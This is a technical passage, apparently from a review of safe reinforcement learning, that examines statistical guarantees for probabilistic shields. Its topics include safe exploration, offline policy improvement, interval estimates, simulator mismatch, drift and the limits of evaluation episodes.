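Violations in a simulator are harmless, so the agent can explore optimistically there, or engineers can sample every state-action pair directly, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do for their 2026 shields. Either way, the robust shield is ready before the first real run.

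### When one action says something about another

Ordinary interval MDPs treat every state-action pair separately, so an agent can't learn about the risk of a blocked action by taking permitted ones. For example, a thousand crossings by the long route don't narrow the intervals for the short one. If engineers know how the risks are related, however, data from permitted actions can also narrow the intervals of blocked ones.

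*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng et al., 2025) lets experts design shields that adapt while the system runs, and uses theorem proving to obtain a probabilistic guarantee for the whole procedure. The expert has to supply the form of the dynamics, leaving only certain quantities unknown. For a vehicle, for example, the unknown might be the friction between tyres and road. The vehicle can measure friction by braking gently at low speed, then use a formula to calculate its stopping distance at high speed without testing it. If the formula is wrong at high speed, the shield may be unsafe even when the measurements are accurate.

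*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method called CoLSAFE-MDP that enlarges a set of states certified as safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value q(s), which must exceed a limit h. The proof works by induction. The agent starts in certified states, and the method adds a state only when its assumptions and the data so far imply that q(s) > h. The method must therefore be able to infer the safety of states the agent hasn't reached from those it has visited, for instance by assuming a limit on how quickly safety can change between neighbours.

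The exploration phase ends after at most

D × |S| × N

steps, where |S| is the number of states, N is the number of visits each state may need, and D allows for travel between visits. With 225 states, 50 visits each and 28 steps of travel per visit, the limit is 315,000 steps. The paper describes this as a worst case in which every state needs its own N visits. In a synthetic grid environment, the method matched the reward of an earlier one, SNO-MDP, while expanding the safe set faster and with much less computation. This guarantee suits places that are either safe or unsafe, and doesn't carry over directly to a crash that happens with probability 0.02.

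### Starting from a safe policy

Engineers often already have a policy with a good record, such as a cautious controller they have used for years. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from such a policy and assumes that it satisfies the safety constraint under every model consistent with the agent's prior knowledge, and with probability at least 1 − δ under the true dynamics. One way to obtain such a policy is to learn a pessimistic model from an existing dataset, with a penalty for leaving the situations the data cover.

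For a shield, a safe starting policy provides something to do while the other actions are still blocked. It also allows a simple form of exploration that keeps the bound. Suppose the starting policy has a violation probability of at most p₀. Before each run, the agent explores freely with probability r and otherwise follows the starting policy for the whole run. Even if every exploratory run ends in a violation, the total probability is at most

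(1 − r)p₀ + r,

which stays within p if r is at most (p − p₀)/(1 − p₀). With p = 0.05 and p₀ = 0.01, the agent may explore in about one run in 25. The guarantee requires no intervals at all, only a correct p₀.

Brorholt and colleagues use a similar figure, 0.05, but apply it to every step instead of every run, so almost every 100-step run includes a random choice. Concentrating the exploration in a few runs gives the agent long stretches of new data and leaves the other runs protected.

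### Exploring on the violation budget

The violation-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues already permits this kind of exploration, because it lets the agent randomise. Suppose the robot in the doorway can either wait, which the graph shows to be safe, or take the long route, which it has never tried and which has a worst-case risk of 1. With a budget of p = 0.05, the robot may take the long route with probability 0.05 and otherwise wait for the rest of the run. A threshold shield that checks each action separately can't permit this.

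As the robot collects samples, the worst-case risk U falls and the permitted probability rises to 0.05/U. The beta test is suitable here because the shield has to change after each crossing. If the route's error share is 0.05 and no crossing ends in a crash, U and the permitted probability change as follows.

| Crossings so far | Worst-case risk | Permitted probability of the next crossing |
|---|---|---|
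| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.13 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 68% |
| 158 | just under 0.05 | 100% |

The expected waiting times add up to about 480 runs before the shield permits the route without restriction, compared with 158 if the robot could cross every time. With confidence 0.95, the violation probability is at most 0.05 in each of these runs. The true risk is 0.005 per crossing, so the expected number of crashes over 158 crossings is only about 0.8.

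This calculation assumes one route and a robot that can wait safely. The experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't test it, because sampling ends before learning starts. In a large model, exploration would take much longer because all the unknown actions in a run share the same budget. The bound also applies before the random choice is made. Once the robot has drawn the 5% chance of taking an untried route, nothing limits the risk of that crossing, which may matter to a person standing nearby.

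A stricter standard forbids any exploratory action that would be unsafe in at least one model that fits the data, which can leave good policies undiscovered forever. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) keeps a pessimistic set of policies that are safe and return to a known safe set under every remaining model. Exploration enlarges this set, but it can't reach safe policies separated from it by possibly unsafe ones. The paper concludes that no algorithm can guarantee finding them. For example, if a robot can test a bridge only by driving onto it, and the bridge collapses in one remaining model, the robot can never cross.

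A violation budget can let the robot cross occasionally, because it allows a small probability of a collapse. But this works only if some of the allowed risk is still unused. If even the safest policy has a worst-case risk above p before training, the agent can't explore within the bound, and the first samples have to come from elsewhere.

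## What can be guaranteed from a fixed dataset?

Samples can also come from a log of an earlier policy's runs. Offline reinforcement learning uses only such a log, so an action that the shield blocks for lack of data stays blocked.

The old policy also determines how often each state is sampled. Suppose it chooses at random among four moves half the time and otherwise follows a rule that never goes left. It then goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A state the robot can reach only by five left moves in a row appears in about one run in 33,000.

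*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) measures this mismatch with a concentrability coefficient, which compares how often a good policy would use each pair with how often the old policy used it. In the log with 900 crossings by the long route and 12 by the short one, a policy that always takes the short route would use it 912/12 = 76 times as often as the old policy did. The number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to the coefficient. Only the pairs that the good policy uses matter, provided the algorithm lowers its value estimates for poorly sampled actions. Similarly, a robust shield needs good coverage of only one safe way through the environment, including the places the robot may reach by chance.

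The old policy's violation probability is the easiest quantity to bound. If 9 of the 912 runs ended in a crash, a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts it below 1.6% with 90% confidence. This calculation doesn't require a graph or transition probabilities, but the bound no longer applies once the policy changes.

### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement tries to change the old policy without making it much worse. If ρ is a policy's expected return (its total reward, with later rewards discounted), the aim is

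Pr( ρ(new) ≥ ρ(old) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the loss the engineers will accept. The simplest method computes the best policy for the observed frequencies and trusts it if every pair has enough samples. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the number as

N∧ = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ),

where V is the largest possible size of the return and γ the discount factor. For 50 states, 4 actions, returns between −1 and 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, this comes to 13.7 million samples of every pair.

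*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of samples required by transforming the MDP. If every state-action pair had only two possible next states, for instance, the factor 2^|S| would become 4, but the formula would still require about 3 million samples.

In SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, engineers choose N∧. Where a state-action pair has fewer than N∧ samples, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability of taking that action. The remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated return. Suppose the old policy waits in the doorway 60% of the time, takes the long route 30% of the time and the short route 10%, and only the short route has too few samples. The new policy still takes the short route 10% of the time. The other 90% goes entirely to either waiting or the long route, whichever has the higher estimated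 return.

Laroche and colleagues prove a bound for this method too, with

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − (estimated gain over the old policy).

In the example with 50 states, N∧ = 3 makes the first term about 428. Two returns between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the bound guarantees nothing. Researchers choose N∧ by what works in practice. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes chose 10 because it seemed the best compromise. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of poorly sampled actions. This variant has no proven guarantee, but in their experiments it was even safer than the proven version.

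"Safe" in this literature means only that the new policy is not much worse than the old one. A robot that crashes in a fifth of its runs under the old policy may crash as often under the new one.

### Shielding both policies

Galesloot and colleagues add an absolute limit by applying their action-threshold shield twice. They first remove the blocked actions from the old policy and divide the probability of those actions equally among the permitted ones. If the old policy waits 60% of the time, takes the long route 30% and takes the gap between the shelves 10%, blocking the gap raises waiting to 65% and the long route to 35%. They then apply the shield again when SPIBB improves this policy. SPIBB keeps the shielded probabilities where data are scarce and otherwise picks the best permitted action, so the new policy never takes a blocked action.

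The improvement guarantee now compares the new policy with the shielded old policy. If the shield removes a high-reward action, the new policy may have a lower return than the original, unshielded policy without violating the guarantee. The guarantee and the intervals have separate error probabilities, and both hold together with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the two.

Galesloot and colleagues also shield a second method, DUIPI, which subtracts a penalty from each action's value based on how uncertain the value estimate is. The shielded version assigns blocked actions a value of minus infinity.

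### Four benchmarks

The experiments use three small environments and one large one. In the table, θ is the action threshold and κ is the tolerance of the fallback rule, which applies in states where no action passes the threshold.

| Benchmark | States | Task | θ | κ | Random part of the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | Reach a goal and avoid five traps | 0.2 | 0.05 | 50% |
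| Wet Chicken | 26 | Steer a boat close to a waterfall without going over | 0.2 | 0.05 or 0.5 | 95% |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 0.2 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Pacman | 117,649 | Cross a maze with two randomly moving ghosts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

(The paper's main text and appendix give different values of κ for Wet Chicken.) The old policies are deliberately poor, and the one for Wet Chicken is almost entirely random. A controller from a real plant would leave the shield less to correct, but its log would also contain fewer examples of risky actions.

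For each dataset size, Galesloot and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times with δ = 0.1. In each repetition, they generated a new dataset, computed a shield and the new policies, and evaluated them in the true environment. The paper plots the average return over all repetitions and over the worst 10 (1%), so the second average reflects bad luck in the data rather than in a single episode.

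With small datasets, the shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones on both measures, and with large datasets the two had similar returns. The gain was generally larger in the worst 1%. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded policies had a higher average return than unshielded policies as a whole, at every dataset size. In the other three environments, some of the worst-1% means fell below the range of the main plots, which stop at −60 for Wet Chicken, −5 for Frozen Lake and −4 for the random MDPs.

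The average return of the shielded methods stayed above zero everywhere except in the random MDPs, where it started slightly below. Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from this sign. Only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a negative return proves that the policy sometimes reaches one. A positive return proves much less. Suppose a policy reaches the goal for a reward of g or fails at a cost of L. Ignoring discounting, its return is positive whenever its probability of failure is below

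g / (g + L).

If the reward g and the cost L are equal, the policy can fail in almost half of its runs. To confirm a failure rate below 1%, the threshold used in Pacman, L would have to be at least 99 times g. The average over 1,000 policies can also hide a few dangerous ones, although the worst-case measure helps with that. The true models of all four environments are known, so a model checker could have calculated each policy's violation probability directly, as Brorholt and colleagues did for their adaptive shields.

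In Frozen Lake, a policy can even have a return that counts as safe and still violate the specification. With little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. Their return was just above zero, which Galesloot and colleagues count as safe. But the specification requires the agent to reach the goal without falling in first, so a run that never reaches the goal violates it.

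### How much of this does the theorem cover?

Theorem 1 in Galesloot and colleagues' paper guarantees that each permitted action has a risk of at most θ only if every state has an action that passes the threshold. The paper doesn't report how often this condition held or how often the fallback was used, but some arithmetic gives a rough idea.

Assume that Pacman has one million transitions. Each interval then gets an error probability of 10⁻⁷, and Hoeffding's half-width is

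√( ln(2 × 10⁷) / (2N) ) ≈ √( 8.41 / N ).

With eight samples or fewer, the half-width exceeds 1, so the interval rules out no probability. The half-width falls to 0.01, the value of θ, only at about 84,000 samples. An action that might get Pacman eaten immediately therefore needs at least that many samples to pass, even if no ghost catches him in the log. Sampling every pair that often would take about 40 billion recorded moves. The required number of samples per pair depends little on the assumed number of transitions. With 7.5 million transitions, which allows each ghost four moves in every state, it rises only to about 94,000.

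Some actions can be shown to be safe from the graph alone, without any samples. If Pacman can reach the exit before either ghost could intercept him, he is safe whatever the probabilities are. The same is true on the ice wherever the agent can choose moves that never slip into a hole and must eventually lead to the goal. The agent reaches the goal even in the worst case because the model gives every existing transition a probability of at least 10⁻⁸.

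In other states, no amount of data would help. When Pacman is in his starting corner and both ghosts are next to it, every move almost certainly has a true risk above 1%, so the assumption of Theorem 1 very probably fails in Pacman at any dataset size. In the random MDPs, each action has four possible next states out of 50. If these and the five traps are drawn uniformly at random, about half of all such models contain a state where every action can lead straight into a trap. Each outcome has an average probability of a quarter, which is above θ = 0.2. Galesloot and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to find a completely safe policy there.

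The fallback is a sensible rule for a poorly known environment and may explain much of the improvement, but θ doesn't limit the risk in the states where the fallback applies.

The comparison also favours the shielded methods because they are given the graph and the unsafe states, while unshielded SPIBB has to estimate from the log where an action can lead. Testing a shield computed from the graph alone, with every interval left at its widest, would show how much of the benefit comes from the samples. Without this test, the results are better evidence for using whatever is known about the graph when data are scarce than for the statistical method.

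Another reason the guarantee does not cover the worst-case results is that, with δ = 0.1, up to 100 of the 1,000 datasets on average may produce an interval that misses the true value, and the 10 worst repetitions could all be among them. The shield helped in those repetitions too, but this is an empirical finding.

Galesloot and colleagues chose values of θ that worked well for small datasets, rather than deriving them from a safety requirement, and kept them for all sizes. As the dataset grew, the worst-case risks fell and more actions passed the threshold, and in some benchmarks the shielded old policy then performed worse. Half or more of that policy is random, so it will sometimes take each additional risky action that the shield permits.

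### Visit counts in a log of runs

Galesloot and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality as if the number of visits to each pair had been fixed in advance. This is correct for a log of runs if the robot passes the doorway at most once per run, the old policy never changed, and the number of runs was fixed. Whether a run reaches the doorway is then determined before the crossing, and the runs are independent, so the crossings in the log are independent draws and fixed-sample intervals remain valid. The proof no longer applies if the company stopped recording after the third crash or adjusted the controller after each one.

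Most benchmarks allow a run to return to the same state-action pair. Karabag and Topcu (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a state that the agent leaves for good with some probability at each step. The number of visits then depends on the outcomes, as with the robot that crossed the gap until it crashed. From a single run, the observed frequency can be off from the true probability by 0.22 on average. In general, this error arises because some next states lead back to the pair more often than others. This is hard to avoid in Wet Chicken, where going over the waterfall sends the boat back to the start of the river.

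Engineers can get independent samples from the log in two ways. They can keep only the first visit to each state-action pair in every run, which wastes most of the data if runs revisit the pair often. Or they can split the log in half, as Li, Shi and colleagues do for runs of limited length. They use one half only to choose a cautious number of transitions for each state and step, then take that many from the other half. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) states that this makes the counts independent of the outcomes with probability at least 1 − 8δ. A designer who splits the log would have to include the 8δ in the total error probability and would lose half the data.

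The other option is to keep all the data and use intervals that hold at every count. Karabag and Topcu prove a bound of this kind, but its constants are far too large for a shield. Even in a model with two states, the bound requires about 13 million samples to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at an error probability of 10⁻⁷. For each of the intervals compared from earlier sections, the table shows how many samples bring the upper end down to 0.01 at the same error probability when an outcome never occurs in the log.

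| Interval | Valid if runs revisit the pair | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, count fixed in advance | Not proven | 84,057 |
| Hoeffding, union bound over a million counts | Yes | 153,134 |
| Clopper-Pearson, count fixed in advance | Not proven | 1,673 |
| Clopper-Pearson, union bound over a million counts | Yes | 3,048 |
| Beta test | Yes | 2,378 |

The one-time correction nearly doubles the number of samples that Hoeffding's inequality needs. The beta test needs 42% more samples than Clopper-Pearson, but only about a thirty-fifth as many as the uncorrected Hoeffding interval. For rare dangers like these, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the beta test would therefore repair the proof and make the shield less restrictive with the same log.

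## Does the stated bound hold in the real environment?

A valid interval takes care of the statistics. Whether the bound then holds depends on how the samples, the model and the computation relate to the place where the agent acts. In the 2026 paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the soundness theorem for unknown environments has one premise about the world, that the true transition probabilities lie within the learned intervals. Applying the theorem to a real robot requires five assumptions, besides a correct graph or a correct p_min:

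1. The samples come from the environment where the agent will act.
2. The transition probabilities in that environment don't change.
3. The recorded state contains everything that affects safety.
4. The labels mark every unsafe state as unsafe.
5. The solver returns values at least as high as the worst-case risks.

The bound can fail if any of these is false, even if every interval is a correct summary of its samples.

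### Bad luck and false assumptions

The error probability δ accounts only for unlucky samples, not for differences between the simulator and the real environment. Suppose the short route from the doorway has a crash probability of 0.02 in the simulator but 0.08 in reality. If a shield built from simulated crossings permits that route at a threshold of p = 0.05, a real robot that takes it will crash on 8% of its crossings. The interval may still be correct for the simulator.

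Choosing a smaller δ makes the interval less likely to miss the simulator's true probability, but it doesn't correct differences between the simulator and the real environment. More simulator samples can increase the risk, because the interval narrows around 0.02 and the shield becomes more likely to permit the route.

If a deployed robot crashes far more often than the stated bound p, engineers can look for the cause by collecting a new dataset from the same source and building a new shield from it. If the new shield also permits the behaviour that led to the crashes, either an assumption is false or at least one interval estimated from the new data misses the true transition probability. When the assumptions hold, the probability of such a miss is at most δ, even if the first dataset also produced one. If δ is small for the new dataset, a false assumption is therefore the more plausible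 explanation.

### A simulator certifies only itself

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw their samples from the same simulator they train the agent in, so the "unknown" environment in their experiments is the simulator itself. This is a reasonable way to study sampling error, but it does not measure how a simulator differs from a real building.

A designer can restore the guarantee by extending each interval by e at both ends, where e is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the simulator's distribution and the real one for every state-action pair. After 500 simulated crossings of the short route, the upper end was 0.039, so at p = 0.05 the shield would allow the route only if e were at most 0.011. Unlimited simulated crossings would raise that limit only to 0.03. With e set to the true difference of 0.06, the shield would correctly block the route.

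By the coupling argument for estimation errors, an error of e per step can change the violation probability by up to Te over T steps. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the change can be up to 0.1, twice the permitted violation probability p.

The allowance has to hold for every state-action pair the agent might use, so a good average match between simulator and reality isn't enough. Simulators may be least accurate near accidents, where engineers have the least real data to compare them with. The allowance must also cover outcomes that the simulator can't produce. If no simulated person steps into the doorway, the model has no transition for that event, and the designer has to add one that leads to an unsafe state with probability up to e.

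Measuring e takes real crossings. If the robot has already crossed 252 times in the real building with 5 crashes, the engineers can compute the interval from those crossings, and the simulator adds nothing for that route. The simulator is useful mainly for actions too dangerous or expensive to try. For those, the engineers have to estimate e from physics or from experience with similar systems, and δ doesn't cover an error in that estimate.

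### Probabilities that change

Suppose wheel wear gradually raises the short route's crash probability from 0.01 to 0.03 over 500 crossings, for an average of 0.02. If 10 of those crossings end in a crash, the Clopper-Pearson interval is the same as before, 0.009 to 0.039, and the shield permits the route. After another 500 crossings at the same rate of wear, the crash probability is 0.05 and still rising.

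Suilen and colleagues state that Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. It also holds for independent trials with different probabilities, but it then bounds the distance between the observed frequency and the average of those probabilities. Hoeffding showed in 1956 that the binomial tails behind Clopper-Pearson intervals also remain valid for this average. In the example, the interval is valid for the average probability over the past 500 crossings, but the shield needs the probability for the next one.

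If the designer knows that the crash probability changes by at most ρ per crossing, they can correct the interval by adding an allowance for that change. The probability i crossings ago was within iρ of the current one, so the average over the last N crossings differs from the current probability by at most ρ(N + 1)/2. The table shows the Clopper-Pearson upper end plus this allowance for ρ = 0.00004, the rate of wear in the example, with an error probability of 0.05 for the route.

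| Recent crossings | Crashes | Upper end for the average | Drift allowance | Upper end for the present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.051 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.051 |

Only the middle row meets p = 0.05. With fewer crossings the interval is too wide, and with more, the oldest crossings are too out of date to reflect current conditions well. Even in the middle row, each further crossing can add 0.00004 to the bound, so the shield has to block the route after about 90 more unless new data have lowered the bound by then.

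In 2022, Suilen and colleagues adapted their linearly updating intervals to environments that change suddenly. They capped the prior strengths, so that all the earlier data together count as no more than a fixed number of trials. Suppose the short route has an interval of 0.0196 to 0.0392 after 500 crossings. The crash probability then jumps to 0.08, and the next 100 crossings produce 8 crashes. Without a cap, the upper end of the interval rises only to 0.046, and a shield with p = 0.05 still permits the route. With the strengths capped at 20 and 30, the upper end rises to 0.073 and the shield blocks the route, but the new interval of 0.070 to 0.073 still does not contain the true value of 0.08.

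Suilen and colleagues tested the cap on a chain of 30 states that the agent had to cross in as few steps as possible. One action advanced the agent with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start, a second advanced it with probability 0.05, and a third advanced it half the time. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 episodes, they swapped the first two actions' probabilities, so the agent had to switch from one to the other. They compared their linearly updating intervals with point estimates and with UCRL2, an established learning algorithm, and gave both similar caps. Only the linearly updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the change, and lower caps led to faster adaptation. They left out Hoeffding intervals because the guarantee for those intervals loses its meaning when the distribution changes.

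These experiments measured how many steps the agent needed, and being sent back to the start did not count as a safety violation. They show that a learner can recover from a change, but they don't establish a bound on the violations that happen before it recovers. A shield needs such a bound because it keeps using the old interval until enough new data arrive.

*Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information* (2026) studies gradual change. It assumes that the agent knows a limit on the drift and receives new information only at certain time steps. It analyzes lost reward, not the probability of a violation, but the drift allowance needs the same kind of assumed limit. Past data can suggest a value for the limit but can't guarantee that future changes, such as someone waxing the floor, will stay within it.

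### When the agent sees more than the shield

Brorholt and colleagues, like most shielding researchers, assume that the environment is an MDP. If the recorded state leaves out something relevant, as in the earlier wet-floor case, the frequencies are averages over the missing variable.

Suppose a robot can cross a yard by an eastern or a western path. In rain, it crashes on the eastern path with probability 0.08 and never on the western one. In dry weather, loose sand on the western path reverses these probabilities. It rains half the time, so each path has an average crash probability of 0.04. The recorded state doesn't include the weather. After 2,500 crossings and 100 crashes on each path, the upper ends of both intervals are just below 0.05, so a shield with p = 0.05 permits both paths.

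An agent that ignores the weather crashes in 4% of its runs, which is within the shield's stated bound. But an agent with a camera can see the weather. If the more dangerous path in each kind of weather is also the faster one, this agent may learn to take it every time and crash in 8% of its runs.

The weather in the yard affects the crash probabilities, so a shield can't safely ignore it as it can the coins in PAC-MAN. Engineers could add the weather to the state, and the samples would then show a risk of about 0.08 on one path and almost none on the other. Hiding the weather from the agent would also work for a single crossing, but an agent that remembers several crossings on the same day might still infer it.

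### Violations that nobody records

Suppose the true crash probability of the short route is 0.08, but the robot's bumper detects only one crash in four. The log counts the other crashes as successful crossings, so the recorded crash rate is 0.02. The interval from 0.009 to 0.039 is correct for detected crashes, but the shield must use the probability of all crashes. If the engineers know that the bumper detects at least a quarter of all crashes, they can divide the upper end by 0.25 to get 0.156, and the shield blocks the route.

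The designer can also forget to label a state as unsafe, and the risk calculation assigns β = 1 only to states with that label. If the top of a staircase counts as an ordinary place to stop, the calculation may give it a risk of 0, and the shield will then let the robot roll towards it. Collecting more samples won't reveal this mistake, because the transition probabilities may all be correct. Someone has to compare the labels with what can go wrong in the building, and check part of the log against a second source, such as video.

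### A solver that stops too early

The last assumption is that the program computes the risk accurately from the transition probabilities. Suppose that in every minute of a patrol, a robot finishes with probability 0.001, crashes with probability 0.001 and otherwise continues. Finishing and crashing are equally likely, so the risk of a crash is 50%. Value iteration from zero gives 0.001 after one round and 0.001998 after two. A program that stops once the value changes by less than 0.001 stops after the second round and reports a risk of 0.2%, even though its transition probabilities are exact.

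A smaller stopping threshold still fails when the transition probabilities are small enough. With a threshold of one in a million, the result is correct to within about 0.0005. But if the robot's probabilities of finishing and crashing at each step are both one in ten million, the program stops after the first round and reports almost no risk, although the true risk is still 0.5. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) that this common stopping rule can lead to arbitrarily wrong results.

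Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) name three algorithms that avoid the error when the model is known: interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration. None is clearly the fastest. The test for an inductive list detects the error whichever program computes β. In the patrol example, applying the equation once more to 0.001998 gives 0.002994. The value rises, so it fails the test and the designer can't use it in a shield.

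### Continuous systems need another error term

Positions, speeds and battery levels vary continuously, so a finite list of states can't describe them exactly. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state of an interval MDP. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system starts, so each interval has to contain the probability for every starting point in that cell.

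Data can't cover every starting point. The method therefore learns a function that predicts the next state, using Gaussian process regression, a technique that also estimates its own uncertainty at each point. (A neural network transforms the inputs first.) The prediction differs from the true function by a regression error, which the intervals must also cover. For each coordinate, Reed and Lahijanian bound this error at a point x by

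σ(x) √(B² − c) + √( (λ(x)/2) ln(2/δ) ),

where σ(x) is the estimated uncertainty, c is a correction based on the sampled points, λ(x) depends on the data and the largest possible noise, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. B is an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function, which roughly measures how sharply the function can bend.

The engineers have to supply both B and the limit on the noise. Suppose a floor has a groove 5 cm wide between sample points 50 cm apart. If B is too small to allow for such a groove, the formula's error term will be too small, and the shield may permit an action that tips the robot over even though the calculation is correct. Choosing too small a B is the continuous counterpart of assuming too large a p_min.

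Reed and Lahijanian build the failure chance δ into each transition interval and state their final bound without a separate confidence level. But the regression error is fixed once the engineers have collected the data, so if it exceeds the error bound in some cell, the robot meets the same error on every visit. The final bound can therefore at best apply to the violation probability averaged over datasets and runs, and it isn't certain to hold for any particular shield.

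Their solver also starts from zero and stops when the values change by less than a small threshold. This hardly matters for a specification that covers only a few steps, because the values settle after a few rounds. A specification without a time limit has the same stopping problem as the patrol example.

The largest test involved an Earth-observing satellite, with six variables, 51,450 states and 125,000 data points for each mode of operation. The shield guaranteed safety only for the next two one-minute steps. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety without a time limit, the algorithm found no safe action. They suspect that the choice of variables was partly responsible, because the model recorded the speed of the satellite's reaction wheels but not their direction. If so, missing information helped make this shield too cautious, whereas in the yard it made the shield unsafe.

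### Testing the bound directly

Reed and Lahijanian also simulated 1,000 satellites that chose their actions at random. All of those with the shield survived for ten orbits, and all of those without it failed well before then. This kind of test treats each run as a single trial that either violates the specification or doesn't, so it needs no transition probabilities. If n independent runs produce no violations, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the violation probability is

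1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 runs this is 0.3%, over a much longer period than the two steps the theorem covers. However, the data and the test both came from the same simulator, Basilisk, so this figure also applies only to it.

The table shows how many episodes are needed to confirm a violation bound with 95% confidence.

| Violation bound p | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
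| 0.5 | 5 episodes | 8 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

As with samples of single transitions, engineers have to choose the number of episodes before they start. Someone who plans 59 episodes, sees a crash and continues to 93 gets two chances to pass. Budde and colleagues describe a sound alternative that uses part of the allowed error for a rough first estimate, then uses that estimate to decide how many further runs to make.

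A good policy can easily fail a short test. If its true violation probability is 0.02, it has only a 30% chance of completing 59 episodes without a violation. In the real world, those 59 episodes would also cause 1.2 crashes on average.

A test in the real environment checks most of the assumptions at once. An inaccurate simulator, a missing variable or a faulty solver can each cause violations that the engineers can count. The test won't reveal wrong labels if it uses the same labels, and its result doesn't cover later changes. The episodes must also be independent and long enough. Fifty-nine crossings on one dry afternoon are weak evidence about rainy days, and ten-minute episodes don't bound the risk of an eight-hour shift.

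The result also applies only to the policy the engineers tested, whereas the theorems for violation-budget shields cover every policy that obeys the shield. A harder test would reward an agent for causing violations and measure how often it succeeds. Engineers would normally run such a test in a simulator, where it can expose errors in the shield's design or code but not in the simulator itself.

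### What 15 episodes can show

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't say whether their 2026 experiments used 15 evaluation episodes for each of the three random seeds or 15 in total. If no episode contained a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a violation per episode would be 18% with 15 episodes and 6.4% with 45.

The 45 episodes can be pooled, but they come from three policies trained separately with different seeds, so the 6.4% limit applies to the policies' average violation probability. If one policy had an 18% chance of violating the specification in each episode and the other two never violated it, the average would be 6%. The chance of seeing no violation in 15 episodes of the unsafe policy would still be about 5%.

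For the four variants that permit violations in half of all episodes, 15 episodes are enough to confirm the bound, even with up to three violations. Neither 15 nor 45 episodes can confirm the 5% bound for ordinary Pacman. Confirming the 1% bound for the timed rule in the gridworld would take 299 episodes without a violation. For these two variants, the safety claim depends on the theorem, and the measurements are only consistent with it.

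The evidence against the shield built from observed frequencies is just as coarse. If the true violation probability is exactly at the 5% bound, 15 episodes will include at least one violation 54% of the time, and one is enough to put the measured rate above the bound. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy exceeds the bound requires three violations in 15 episodes. Because these environments run in a simulator, several hundred episodes per policy would have been easy to add.
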